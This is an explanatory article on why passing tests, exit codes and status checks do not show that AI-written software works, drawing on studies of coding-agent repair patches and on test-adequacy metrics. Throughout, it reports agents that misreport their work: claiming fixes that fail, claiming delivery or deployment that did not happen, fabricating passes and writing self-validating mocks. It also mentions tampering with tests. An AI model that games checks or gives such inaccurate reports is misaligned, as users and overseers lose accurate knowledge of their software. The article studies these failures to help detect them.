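# When passing tests do not show that AI-written software is finished

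## What does a passing check observe, and what is it taken to show?

A software test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. Programmers have long used tests to catch mistakes before users encounter them. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and report on their work with little supervision, also use tests to decide whether they have finished. When the tests pass, the agent usually stops and tells its user that the feature works or that the fix is live. That statement can be false even if the tests are sound and really did pass, because a test shows only how one version of some code behaved under one set of conditions, not what will happen when somebody uses the software.

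A typical test calls a function with a chosen input and compares the returned value with an expected one, using a line called an assertion. If a function converts milliseconds to seconds, the test might call it with 1,250 and assert that the result is 1.25. The test oracle is whatever decides whether a test passes, and in most tests it is the assertion (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026, *All Smoke, No Alarm*). A test without an assertion passes as long as nothing crashes, and agents often write tests with weak or missing assertions.

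Tests often replace the parts of a system that are slow, costly or outside the programmer's control. A test of a payment page, for example, rarely charges a real card. It uses a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer, and checks how the page handles that answer without involving the real payment service.

People and agents receive results as short summaries. When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention zero means it met no error. Continuous integration is a service that automatically builds and tests code whenever someone sends changes to a shared repository. It posts the outcome next to the change as a status check, usually a green tick or a red cross. Systems that run software for users post similar statuses, such as "healthy". A result that someone reads as success is a success signal. Each signal depends on an observed state, meaning the code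 and version that ran, the inputs, the environment and the time. A completion claim is broader, stating that the requested work is done and has its intended effect.

Even the pass-or-fail part of a signal can mislead. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, distinguishes between the check requested, whether the run entered the code under test, the outcome, the completion claim, and the wider adequacy of the software. If the test runner crashes before it reaches the test, Gao records the result as unknown, because no assertion has failed. In one of Gao's repair episodes, an agent's edit broke a function in the web framework Django that the test runner needed. Both requested test suites ended as unknown, but the agent still claimed a fix.

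### How an agent decides that it is done

An agent works in a loop. It reads files, makes an edit, runs a command, reads the output and chooses what to do next, until it chooses to stop. In the test environment from *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent has one tool for running commands, one for editing files and one for submitting its result. When it submits, it can flag the work as unverified. Declaring the task complete is therefore another action the agent chooses, based on whatever evidence it has gathered by then.

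A passing check can be weak evidence that software is finished. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, the documentation for its coding agent, Claude stops when the work looks done. Anthropic advises users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite or a build's exit code. Claude then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes.

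Some evidence suggests that this advice helps. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 52.8 to 66.5. The original agent wrote a solution, re-read its code, found no problems and stopped. LangChain changed several things at once, but according to the slides, the largest share of the gain came from a single rule requiring the agent to run a verification pass before declaring itself done.

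Running a check is better than rereading the code, but it also determines when the agent stops. Once the check passes, nothing in the loop prompts the agent to look at what the check does not observe.

### 1,297 passing tests and a missing column

In a single session, a coding agent added timing measurements to three similar web services. Each service calls an outside system, and the new code had to record the time before the call, calculate the elapsed time afterwards, include it in the service's response and save it to the database. All 1,297 tests passed. The developer who reviewed the work felt that something was wrong with one of the services, so he opened its database model, the file that tells the program which columns a table has. It had no column for the timing value.

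The change needed five pieces in every service:

| Piece of the change | Two of the services | The remaining service |
|---|---|---|
| Code that computes the elapsed time | Present | Present |
| Return value that carries it | Present | Present |
| Request handler that assigns it to the database object | Present | Present |
| Column in the database model | Present | Missing |
| Migration (a script that adds the column to an existing database) | Present | Missing |

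The tests missed this for two reasons. First, they built fresh databases from the model definitions, so any column missing from the model would also be missing from the test database, and the two would not conflict. Second, no test sent the new value through the complete write path, from the request to a committed transaction (a write that the database has made permanent).

The omission can also produce no error. In SQLAlchemy, a Python library that moves data between program objects and database tables, a value assigned to an attribute that the model does not map stays on the object in memory. The commit succeeds and stores the other columns, but not that value. The write does raise an error if the model has the column but the real table lacks it.

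The developer later built a small reconstruction with fictional services and introduced defects one at a time. When he left out the migration, the code worked on a fresh database but failed on an existing one. When he sent the data to the database without committing it, a check on the original object passed, but a fresh read found no new row. Both are examples of a false pass, in which a plausible check passes although the claim it is meant to support is false.

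The original suite covered only the behavior its 1,297 tests exercised, on databases created for those tests. Passing was taken to show that each of the three services would store its timing value and return it later. Passing supports that conclusion only if at least one test would have failed when a service did not store the value. None would have, and adding a thousand more tests of the same kind would not have changed that.

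A weaker inference probably contributed to the defect. The agent had applied the same pattern three times, and with two complete examples it was easy to assume that the third was complete too. The repair took three lines: a column definition, an import and a migration.

### The older roots of the problem

Edsger Dijkstra described the limits of a passing test in *On the reliability of programs*, long before language models wrote code. His example was the multiplication instruction of his university's computer. The machine worked with 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications per second, trying all of them would take 2^40 seconds, which he put at 30,000 years. Any feasible test samples a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones. He concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs but never to show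 their absence".

His remedy was to reason from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. The developer did this on a small scale when he read the database model and found the missing column, which no test result had revealed.

Dijkstra's line is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the quotation, notes that tests do rule out bugs for the inputs tried, and that a function with a finite set of inputs can in principle be tested on all of them. This is correct, provided that "input" covers everything that can affect the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the word "stimulus" for this wider notion, which includes configuration, platform settings, the contents of database tables and the act of resetting the system before a test. By that standard,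 a newly built empty database and a live one holding last year's rows are different inputs, so 1,297 passes on the empty database do not show that the software works on the live one.

The survey's main subject is the test oracle problem: given an input, how does anyone tell correct behaviour from incorrect? A complete formal specification would settle the matter, but most projects have none, and a person ends up either judging the output or writing an assertion that captures part of the judgement. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work of 1978 and give it a precise form. Let *a* be a sequence of stimuli and observed responses. An oracle *D* accepts or rejects *a*. An imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, always gives the right answer. Then:

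- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that whatever it accepts is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts whatever is correct.

These definitions help locate the fault in a false pass. Sometimes the oracle is unsound, so the test runs the relevant operation and the assertion passes even though the result is wrong. In the missing-column case, however, every assertion may have been right about what it compared. The claim was that a service could store a value, commit it and read it back, and nobody had run that sequence. Improving the existing assertions would not have helped unless someone also added that run.

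### From the edit to the user

A code change passes through several states before it affects anyone. A commit is a recorded version of the code. Pushing sends commits to a shared repository, where they sit on a branch, a named line of development. A pull request proposes to merge one branch into another, usually the main one. After the merge, a person or an automated process still has to deploy the new version by starting it on the machines that serve users. The user path is how a user reaches the behaviour, whether through a public command, a page, an interface or a deployed service.

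| State | Typical success signal | What the signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | The edit is saved | Whether the code compiles, and whether anything calls it |
| Build | Exit code zero | Whether the program does what the user asked |
| Test environment | All tests pass | Whether real data, settings and services behave like the test ones |
| Pushed commit | The repository accepts the push | Whether this is the branch the user meant |
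| Merged commit | The pull request shows as merged | Whether it contains the latest fix, and whether anyone has deployed it |
| Running process | A "healthy" status | Which version is running |
| User path | The requested result appears | Other inputs, other users and later changes |

Agents make mistakes at most of these steps. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a developer challenged a coding agent's statement about the work and the agent then admitted the problem. In one, the agent was asked to turn a text field into a dropdown menu. It updated a form component, passed a build and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text fields. In another, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and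 reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the changes had not been delivered as requested.

Timing causes similar problems. One agent pushed a fix and reported that it was already on the pull request, but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Another called production "deployed and healthy" based on the status of an older commit.

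A change can also take effect in the running software without changing what the user sees. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the results. The interface sent its own limit of 100 with each search, so the new default never applied.

These edits, builds, tests and pushes all happened, but in each conversation the agent had evidence about one state and made a claim about another. Yang and colleagues selected disputes in which the agent conceded, so the cases show how this mismatch arises but not how often.

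Agents often report on their work so soon that the later states are easy to skip. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* describes the traditional order in which evidence arrives: continuous integration results minutes after the change, a tester's findings days later, and evidence from production weeks later. An agent that writes its work report (its account to the user of what it changed, checked and achieved) at the end of a session will often have seen only the result of its own check. If the report also describes production, that part is a prediction, even if it is worded as an observation.

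### Fabrication, tampering, flaky tests and false rejections

Several other problems produce the same disappointed user and call for different remedies.

An agent fabricates a test result when it reports a pass that never occurred. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the records of their work. In the tasks that required building an agent from scratch, six reports contradicted the record. Four of those described code as working or verified when the code, or the relevant path through it, had never run in its final form. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes fabrication, where the agent never produced the number it reports, from misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run.

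The mismatch between a passing check and a completion claim is closer to misattribution, though some cases are borderline. Code that never ran in its final form may have passed in an earlier draft, in which case a real pass is attributed to the wrong version. Yang and colleagues describe another borderline case, in which an agent kept only the line of a code checker's output that gave the number of files checked, 236, and then announced "All clean". The check had run, but that line did not show that it had found no errors.

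Tampering means changing the tests to make them pass, for instance by deleting assertions or skipping tests that fail. Chen and colleagues count requests to tamper as unsafe behaviour, separately from whether the agent's final report is accurate. Comparing the test files before and after the session will usually expose tampering. It would have exposed nothing in the missing-column case, because the tests kept passing without a change to any existing test.

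A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, often because the result depends on timing, the network or the order in which tests run. The standard way to detect flakiness is to run the test several times. The suite with the missing column could still have passed every time, because none of the runs included the operation that mattered.

The opposite error is a false rejection, in which a check fails work that meets the request. A test might demand one exact wording of an error message when the user asked only for a clear one. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle incomplete if it rejects correct behaviour and unsound if it accepts wrong behaviour. They add that test oracles cannot, in general, be both sound and complete, so a team that tightens its checks to prevent false passes should expect to reject some good work too.

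## How can a test pass when the requested operation does not work?

An assertion passes whenever its condition holds, whatever the cause. A test can therefore pass when the operation the user asked for does nothing, if something else satisfies the condition. Gao looked for such cases in patches (sets of edits to existing code) that coding agents had written for known bugs in open-source software. For most of these bugs, Gao could compare the faulty original code and the agent's patch with the official fix that the project's maintainers had adopted.

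Gao's main method was to change one fragment of a patch, leave the tests and test runner alone, and run the checks again. If restoring one deleted line changes a result, the deletion caused the old result, at least on the path that the test follows. In several cases, Gao also made a version that differed only by a comment, to confirm that editing the file did not by itself change the results. In other runs, Gao traced the code as it executed, and interpreted a trace only if the checks gave the same results with and without tracing.

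### A flush that does nothing

Programs often hold text in a buffer, a temporary store in memory, and send it to the screen in batches. Flushing the buffer sends its contents immediately. In Django, commands run from a terminal print through a wrapper, an object that passes text to the underlying output. A report on Django's issue tracker found that this wrapper had no flush method of its own and inherited one that does nothing. In *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work*, Riccardi later described the effect on people running a long database migration. The terminal showed the heading "Running migrations:" and then nothing until the work was over, when the migration's name and "OK" appeared together. Riccardi expected to see the name before the work began.

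The natural repair is to give the wrapper a flush method that calls the underlying output's flush. Devstral, one of Gao's two models, did this. The other, Qwen, added a call to the underlying flush in the wrapper's write method and left the wrapper's own flush unchanged.

The official test replaces the underlying flush with a mock and runs a small command that writes "Working...", flushes, and writes "OK". The test then checks that the program called the mock.

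| Step in the test | Original code | Qwen's patch | Devstral's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | No underlying flush | Underlying flush runs | No underlying flush |
| Call flush | No underlying flush | No underlying flush | Underlying flush runs |
| Write "OK" | No underlying flush | Underlying flush runs | No underlying flush |
| Assert that an underlying flush happened | Fails | Passes | Passes |

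The assertion checks a flag on the mock that turns true at the first call and stays true until someone resets the mock, a step the mock library's documentation illustrates. The official test never resets it, so a flush during the first write satisfies the assertion just as well as one during the flush call. Gao's trace of Qwen's patch recorded two underlying flushes, both from the writes rather than from the line that calls flush.

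Gao isolated the requested operation by clearing the mock's record after a write and then calling the wrapper's flush. The official fix and Devstral's patch each produced a new underlying flush, but Qwen's patch did not.

A user might not notice that the wrapper's flush method is broken. In Riccardi's migration, Qwen's patch would probably have made the missing line appear on time, because it flushes after every write. The broken method matters when text reaches the underlying output without going through the wrapper. In one of Gao's variations, the command wrote directly to the underlying output and then called the wrapper's flush, but with Qwen's patch this did not flush the underlying output. The patch also raises an error on output objects that can write but have no flush method, because it calls flush unconditionally. The original code and the official fix both accept such objects. Neither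 problem affected the official test.

### Cleanup can satisfy the same assertion

Gao expected the correct repairs to produce one underlying flush in this test, but the trace recorded two. The extra flush appears to happen when Python destroys the wrapper object. According to Python's documentation, destroying a stream object calls its close method, which flushes the stream. Django's wrapper inherited this behaviour from Python's text-stream class, so once the wrapper has a working flush method, destroying the wrapper calls it.

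A later Django report supports this explanation. In *Fix ignored exceptions in OutputWrapper.flush()*, Johnson investigated errors that appeared on screen after tests had passed. They occurred when Python destroyed a wrapper whose underlying output had already closed, which called flush on that output. Johnson reproduced the error in a few lines that create a wrapper and close its underlying output, without running a test or command.

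Gao then ran six versions of the flush test with the same assertion. In some, the command skipped the explicit flush or wrote directly to the underlying output. In others, the test kept a reference to the wrapper so that Python could not destroy it before the assertion ran.

| Form of the test | Official fix and Devstral's patch | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Pass, 2 flushes | Pass, 2 flushes |
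| No explicit flush | Pass, 1 flush | Pass, 2 flushes |
| Direct writes, explicit flush | Pass, 2 flushes | Fail, 0 flushes |
| Direct writes, no explicit flush | Pass, 1 flush | Fail, 0 flushes |
| Direct writes, no explicit flush, wrapper kept alive | Fail, 0 flushes | Fail, 0 flushes |
| Unchanged, but wrapper kept alive | Pass, 1 flush | Pass, 2 flushes |

The test still passes if someone deletes the line that calls flush from a correct repair, because cleanup flushes the text when the command ends. That would meet a requirement to send out all text by then, but it is too late for somebody watching a long migration.

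This also means that a reviewer can't tighten the test by deleting the flush line and accepting a patch only if the test then fails, because that rule would wrongly reject the official fix. Gao's criterion is narrower. After the earlier record is cleared, a call to the wrapper's flush must cause an underlying flush before the call returns, so earlier writes and later cleanup cannot satisfy it.

Gao's experiment did not establish the exact chain of calls during cleanup. Johnson's error messages come closer, since they show Python reaching the wrapper's flush method during destruction. In newer versions of Django, the wrapper no longer inherits directly from the stream class, so the cleanup flush should not occur. The same unedited test file would then provide slightly different evidence.

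### Two programs with the same results

The flush case leads to a more general argument. For a patched program *P*, let *T*(*P*) be the results of the official test on three versions of the code: the original, *P* itself and the official fix. Let *O*(*P*) be 1 if an explicit flush reaches the underlying output after someone clears the record, and 0 if it does not. Write *P*q for Qwen's patch and *P*d for Devstral's. Gao found:

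- *T*(*P*q) = *T*(*P*d) = (FAIL, PASS, PASS)
- *O*(*P*q) = 0 and *O*(*P*d) = 1

No rule can determine *O* from *T* alone, because *T* is (FAIL, PASS, PASS) for both Qwen's and Devstral's patches, but *O* is 0 for Qwen's and 1 for Devstral's.

The test fails on the faulty code and passes on both repairs. These results (FAIL, PASS, PASS) would reassure most programmers, and they show that the test responds to the original bug, but they don't show whether an explicit flush works. Even a more careful reviewer or a more capable model couldn't tell the repairs apart from these results alone, because both repairs pass, though someone could tell them apart by reading the source.

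Gao's argument from the pair is limited to rules that use only the three outcomes. It does not refute methods that also record which commands an agent ran or what each test observed.

Gao built a larger example from json-c, a library for handling JSON data in the language C. The library could look up an entry by an encoded key, but it treated the encoded key differently when assigning or removing an entry. Gao made one version that decoded the key for assignment, one that decoded it for removal and one that did both, and compared them with the original and a copy that differed only by a comment. All five versions passed the same 28 tests from the library's developers. Further checks separated them:

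| Version | Assignment checks passed, of 144 | Removal checks passed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with or without the extra comment | 36 | 4 |
| Decodes for assignment only | 144 | 4 |
| Decodes for removal only | 36 | 12 |
| Decodes for both | 144 | 12 |

The versions behaved in four different ways, yet all produced the same test results. No agent wrote them, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence of how agents behave.

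### Code that stops the tests from starting

Sometimes an agent's patch changes code that the test runner depends on. This is a particular risk in pytest, a widely used program for running Python tests, because its developers test pytest with pytest.

The requested change was small. Python puts a "b" in the mode of a file opened for binary data, and pytest's replacement for standard output had a "b" in its mode even though it handles text. The official fix, in Hahler (2019), *Merge pull request #5262 from asottile/mode_non_binary*, removes the letter. Qwen also edited a neighbouring function and deleted the line that returned its result. Because pytest calls that function when it starts, pytest crashed before running any of Gao's four checks.

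Gao undid the two parts of the edit separately. When Gao restored only the deleted return line, the tests ran. The three control tests passed, but the test for the requested change failed. When Gao undid only the mode edit, pytest still could not start. The deleted line had therefore caused the crash, and the crash had hidden that the requested repair did not work either.

Qwen did not claim to have finished this task. The agent that claimed a Django fix after two unknown results had broken startup in a similar way. Three other attempts on the same issue also blocked startup, but none included a claim of success. For these four patches, Gao used Django's original function during startup and switched back to the agent's version before the tests began. Both tests then ran on all four patches, and every patch failed both.

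This substitution is useful for diagnosis, but passing a test with it would not show that the software works normally. Gao demonstrated this with an artificial fault that affected only startup. The faulty version passed with the substitution but could not start without it.

A crash is reported as a pass if a later step treats the missing result as a success. Gao ran a helper script from Superpowers, an open-source project, on a machine without npm, the tool that runs JavaScript tests. The script could report that all tests were clean even though no test code had run. Gao caused this failure deliberately, and it does not show how the script behaves when npm is properly installed.

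Reporting settings can also change a test program's exit code. In Catch2, a test framework for C++, Gao ran a test that threw an unexpected exception. The program correctly ended with exit code 1, but when Gao turned on the option to report successful assertions, it ended with exit code 0. An agent that relied on the exit code alone would have treated that second run as a success. With the official fix, the program returns 1 in every mode.

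### A test of the property next door

Django's development server has an autoreloader, which watches a project's files and restarts the server when one changes. Chackerian reported in *Django 2.2 autoreloader is failing intermittently (not using watchman)* that the autoreloader usually detected the first change to a file but could miss later ones. The failures left nothing in the log.

The reloader repeatedly takes a snapshot, a list of files with the time each was last changed. Devstral's patch removed duplicate entries from that list. The patch passed both tests Gao had named for the task and a further check with real files, and the agent reported the bug fixed. Those tests examined the contents of a single snapshot, but users needed the reloader to compare each snapshot with the next and announce any differences.

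Gao tested Devstral's patch for a file reloader by giving one file the modification times 100, 101 and 102 while the clock read 100.75, 101.75 and 102.75. A correct reloader should report two changes, but the patched one reported none. Its code recorded a new file only if the file's modification time was later than the previous clock reading, and on this schedule the file's time was always slightly earlier. The reloader therefore never stored a first time to compare later ones with.

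The official tests also included one for the name of the reloader's background thread, which Devstral's patch failed. Gao repaired the name and the missing first record separately:

| Version | Snapshot test | Thread-name test | Changes announced, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Devstral's patch | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| Patch with thread name repaired | Pass | Pass | 0 |
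| Patch with first record stored | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| Patch with both changes | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| Official fix | Pass | Pass | 2 |

Fixing the thread name makes both official tests pass, but the reloader remains as unresponsive as before. Storing the first record makes the reloader work, but one test still fails. An agent trying to make every listed test pass would have had a reason to fix the name but no reason to fix the fault that users had reported.

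Gao designed this schedule after seeing the patch, so it can't be used to estimate how often the fault would occur in practice. Some file systems record times coarsely, so the schedule is plausible. The log Chackerian posted contains a modification time in whole seconds. For a change that was detected, it contains no previously stored time for that file.

The official fix was also flawed. Tom Forbes, the developer who wrote it, could not reproduce the bug himself and accepted the fix after a user had run it for a week without trouble. He later reported in *StatReloader does not update file times if notify_file_changed() is triggered* that a change to a translation file could set off repeated notifications. Django's developers traced this regression to the earlier fix. The user's week of ordinary use had covered the missed reloads but apparently not a change to a translation file. Agreement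 with an official fix is therefore useful evidence about a patch, but the official fix can itself get related behaviour wrong.

### A decoder that allocates memory only once

The result of an operation can depend on what the program did before. Gao found an example in zstd, a library for compressing and decompressing data. Programs can give zstd their own allocator, the routine that supplies memory. In this case, the decoder had to unpack an empty frame (a valid unit of compressed data with no content) without requesting more memory from the allocator during the call.

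The original decoder always returned the correct output. It requested four bytes on first use but none after a warm-up call, because by then it already had what it needed. The official fix requested none in both cases, as did a version into which Gao had copied only one condition from that fix.

The old decoder made an extra memory request only when the first frame it decoded was empty. A test that had already decoded something, or that started with a frame containing data, would therefore have passed on both the old and the repaired code. When Gao made the allocator refuse requests during the measured call, the old decoder failed on first use but worked if it had decoded something before. The fault can therefore stop a program from getting its data when memory runs out.

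This experiment did not involve agents, but it is relevant to them because a test suite commonly runs many operations in one process, and an earlier operation can set up the state that makes a later one pass.

### Work that begins after shutdown reports that it has ended

The database system Neon deletes some files in the background, in operations it calls purges. When Neon shuts down, the component responsible for purges has to wait for all of them to finish. Neon uses a task tracker from Tokio, a library for running many tasks at once in the programming language Rust. According to Tokio's documentation, waiting on the tracker ends when the tracker is closed and empty. New tasks can still start after it is closed.

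An intermediate version of Neon's code first checked that the tracker was open and registered the purge afterwards. Gao paused the program between these two steps, which produced the following order of events:

1. A purge request finds the tracker open.
2. The program pauses the request before registering it.
3. Shutdown closes the tracker, finds no tasks in it and returns.
4. The request resumes, registers its task and starts deleting files.

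A check at the end of step 3 correctly shows that the tracker is closed and empty. But purging has not finished, because one purge has passed the entrance check and has not yet been added to the count.

In Tokio's source code, the tracker stores a single number, adding 2 for each task and 1 when somebody closes it. The value 1 therefore means closed and empty. In the faulty order, the request checks the number while it is 0. Closing the tracker then raises it to 1, so shutdown returns. Registration raises it to 3, but too late for shutdown to wait for the task.

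The version that Neon's developers merged obtains a token, which counts as a task, before it checks whether the tracker is open. The number is already 2 when shutdown begins, and closing the tracker raises it to 3. Shutdown must wait until the purge ends and releases its token, which lowers the number to 1. Gao got the same behaviour by adding one line to the intermediate version.

Every version Gao tried handled normal purges correctly, rejected requests made after closing and waited for work that had already registered. The faulty versions behaved differently from the correct ones only when there was a pause in one narrow interval. Gao forced that pause, using the extracted component with real file deletion, and did not measure how often it would happen in a running Neon server.

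### A mock that supplies the answer

Agents often write a short script to check their own repair. If the script replaces the faulty component with a mock, the mock can return the result that the real component was supposed to compute. The script then passes whether or not the repair works.

Gao searched 2,283 agent submissions for scripts that appeared to do this, read the source of the 35 candidates, and found five that met the conditions. For each of the five, Gao tested four versions of the code: the original, the agent's patch, the official fix and a version with only a comment added. Each test included the agent's script, a check of the requested behaviour and a control. The agents' scripts passed on all four versions, but the checks of the requested behaviour passed only on the official fix.

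Running such a script on the original code would have exposed it, because a check that passes before the repair gives no evidence that the repair did anything. In two of the five cases, one in Django and one in the documentation tool Sphinx, the agent submitted its work after the simulation succeeded. The other three agents reached their budget limits.

In another Django case among the five, the script used much more of the real software, importing Django itself and running part of its database layer. But a mock filled the store of query results directly, so Django never ran the code that had to put the records in order when building the database query. A reviewer would have missed this by checking only whether the script used the real package, and not whether the code under repair produced the value that the script examined.

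### How far these cases reach

Gao's main repair experiments comprise 118 episodes on 31 tasks. They used two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B (about 30 billion parameters) and Devstral Small 2 (about 24 billion). Both are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may make different mistakes. Gao chose the tasks because they could reveal these mechanisms, and several attempts on one task are not independent discoveries. For example, the two Qwen runs on the flush bug produced the same patch.

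Across Gao's groups, there were 33 episodes in which the agent declared a fix and both named tests passed on the final code. The other 85 did not meet that standard. These counts do not estimate how often passing tests mislead, because the tasks were not a random sample and the groups worked under different conditions.

The evidence comes from a preprint by one author, Gao, who used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to help write the text and prepare the experimental and analysis code. Gao has not yet released the archive of runs, so outsiders cannot check most of the results directly. The explanation of the cleanup flush is better supported than most because Python's documentation and Johnson's report match it.

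Existing tests would also have caught several of the defects that the two named tests missed. In one pytest task, both models changed a search for warnings so that it matched only the exact category requested. A user searching for any warning could then no longer find one in a more specific category, even though pytest had recorded it correctly. The patch failed broader tests already in the project.

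Qwen's patch to Django similarly fixed the ordering of records by their primary key (the value that identifies each record) but broke their ordering through a related table. All six final checks passed because the tests selected for the task covered only the original bug, but Django's existing tests for related ordering failed. When Gao restored the expression that Qwen had deleted, related ordering worked again but the original bug returned.

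Running more of the project's own test suite would have been enough to catch these patches. The flush patch was harder to catch because it passed the official test for the bug and every additional official check that Gao had prepared for it.

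## Would the tests notice if the code they run were wrong?

Changing code and rerunning the tests, as Gao did, can also help measure how much of a program the tests check and how much they merely run. Researchers plant faults throughout the program and estimate this by counting how many make a test fail.

Teams more often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. They may count statements or branches, which are the directions a program can take at a decision such as an "if". Low coverage is a clear warning, because no test can detect a fault in code that never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would detect faults, since a test can execute all of the code without checking any results.

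### From coverage to the oracle gap

Mutation testing directly measures how well tests detect faulty code. A tool makes a small change to the program and reruns the tests. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) gives the example of changing "size > 0" to "size > 1". The changed program is called a mutant. If a test fails on it, the tests have killed the mutant; otherwise, it has survived. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number generated. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them and a perfect score may be impossible.

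Schuler and Zeller proposed checked coverage, which counts a statement only if it influences a value that an assertion examines. As Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain explain in *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026), the method starts at the assertion and works backwards through a recorded run, collecting every statement that contributed to the value. This collection is called a dynamic backward slice. A statement that ran but belongs to no slice is covered but not checked.

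Influence does not guarantee detection, however. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a statement can feed into an assertion whose condition is never false. Checked coverage would count that statement, although the assertion can't fail. They propose comparing coverage with the mutation score instead, and call the difference the oracle gap:

oracle gap = coverage − mutation score

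A large positive gap suggests that the tests run a lot of code but check little of it. The gap can be negative when the code that the tests skip (such as logging) produces few mutants and the tests check the rest well.

Their opening example compares two cryptocurrency projects. The tests for Bitcoin Core's transaction verification covered 98.7% of the statements and killed 75.85% of the mutants, a gap of about 23 points. Algorand's tests for comparable code covered only 90% of the statements but killed 99.7% of the mutants, a gap of about −10 points. Coverage and mutation score therefore rank the two projects' tests in opposite orders.

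Jain and colleagues also read the 26 files in 45 popular Java projects that had more than 80% coverage but a mutation score below 20%. The tests for at least 12 of the files clearly lacked several assertions, and the tests for another seven lacked one particular kind of assertion. The last seven files were false alarms, caused for instance by mutations to log messages. A large gap between coverage and mutation score is therefore a good reason to inspect a file, but someone still has to read it to tell whether assertions are missing.

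### Forcing each branch the other way

The oracle gap describes a file or a project, and a developer who wants to improve the tests needs to know which decisions they fail to check. Veritas, a tool that Rahman and colleagues built for Java, gives an answer for each branch. It works in four steps:

1. Veritas finds the two-way decisions in the compiled program and treats each direction as a separate outcome.
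2. It runs the test suite twice and records which way each test goes at each decision. It keeps only the tests that pass both times and follow the same path.
3. For each outcome, it builds a mutant in which the decision always goes that way. It reruns the tests that had reached the decision, on both the mutant and the original program.
4. It counts a covered outcome as checked only if forcing the opposite one changes a test's path, that test passes on the original and fails on the mutant, and this outcome is the first point at which the two paths differ.

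The last condition ties the failure to the branch in question. If *B* is the set of all outcomes, *C* the covered ones and *Q* the checked ones, then coverage is |*C*| / |*B*| and checked coverage is |*Q*| / |*B*|.

Rahman and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that decides whether two intervals are adjacent, meaning that they touch without overlapping. An interval here includes its start but not its end, so [0, 10) and [10, 20) touch. The function makes three decisions:

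- *d*1: does the first interval end where the second starts?
- *d*2: does the second interval end where the first starts?
- *d*3: are the intervals free of overlap?

It returns true if *d*1 or *d*2 is true and *d*3 is also true. Three decisions with two outcomes each give six outcomes. (The example ignores the decisions inside the separate function that tests for overlap.)

The original test makes two calls. It asserts that [0, 10) and [10, 20) are adjacent, and that [0, 10) and [5, 20) are not. In the first call *d*1 is true, so the program skips *d*2 and finds *d*3 true. In the second call *d*1 and *d*2 are both false, so the program skips *d*3. The test has covered four of the six outcomes, or 66.7%. Veritas then forces each of the four the other way:

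| Covered outcome | Forced to | Original test | Original plus added test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*1 true | False | Fails | Fails |
| *d*1 false | True | Passes | Fails |
| *d*2 false | True | Passes | Fails |
| *d*3 true | False | Fails | Fails |
| Checked coverage | | 2 of 6 (33.3%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |

The third column has two passes because the program can take the wrong path and still return the right answer. When Veritas forces *d*1 or *d*2 to true on the overlapping intervals, the program goes on to *d*3, finds the overlap and returns false anyway. A slice would count both outcomes as checked, because the asserted value depends on them.

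The added test asserts that [0, 10) and [15, 20) are not adjacent. These intervals neither touch nor overlap, so *d*3 no longer masks a wrong answer from *d*1 or *d*2. Checked coverage rises to 66.7%, while ordinary coverage stays at 66.7% because the new test takes no new branch. If someone makes the plausible mistake of writing *d*1 as "ends at or before the start of the second", the original test still passes but the added one fails. The original assertions were already strict, but the suite had no input for which the correct and incorrect code gave different results.

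### Results on eleven Java projects

Rahman and colleagues ran Veritas on eleven open-source Java libraries, whose tests covered 32,944 of 51,382 outcomes. Veritas counted 26,280 of the covered outcomes (79.8%) as checked. For another 5,999 (18.2%), forcing the opposite direction changed the path but no test failed, and the remaining 2% gave no clear result. The libraries are established projects whose developers maintain the tests, so the figures describe good conventional practice rather than the work of coding agents.

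Tests with full coverage could still miss errors. Of the 2,609 methods in which the tests covered every outcome, a third had at least one outcome that Veritas could flip without making a test fail. One such method builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests ran all eight of its branches, but Veritas could flip seven of them unnoticed because the assertions checked only that the text existed and began with a fixed prefix.

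Not every such branch is a weakness in the tests. The team examined 22 of them, two from each project:

- In 11 cases, the flipped branch gave the same result for the inputs in the tests, so detection would need a different input, as in the interval example.
- In eight, about a third, the flip changed some internal state but not the program's relevant results. One of these branches only guarded a log message.
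- In two, the flip made a visible difference that no assertion checked.
- The last was a side effect of how Veritas records a run.

The 18.2% therefore includes branches that no test needs to check. The sample is too small, and spread too evenly across projects of very different sizes, to estimate how many.

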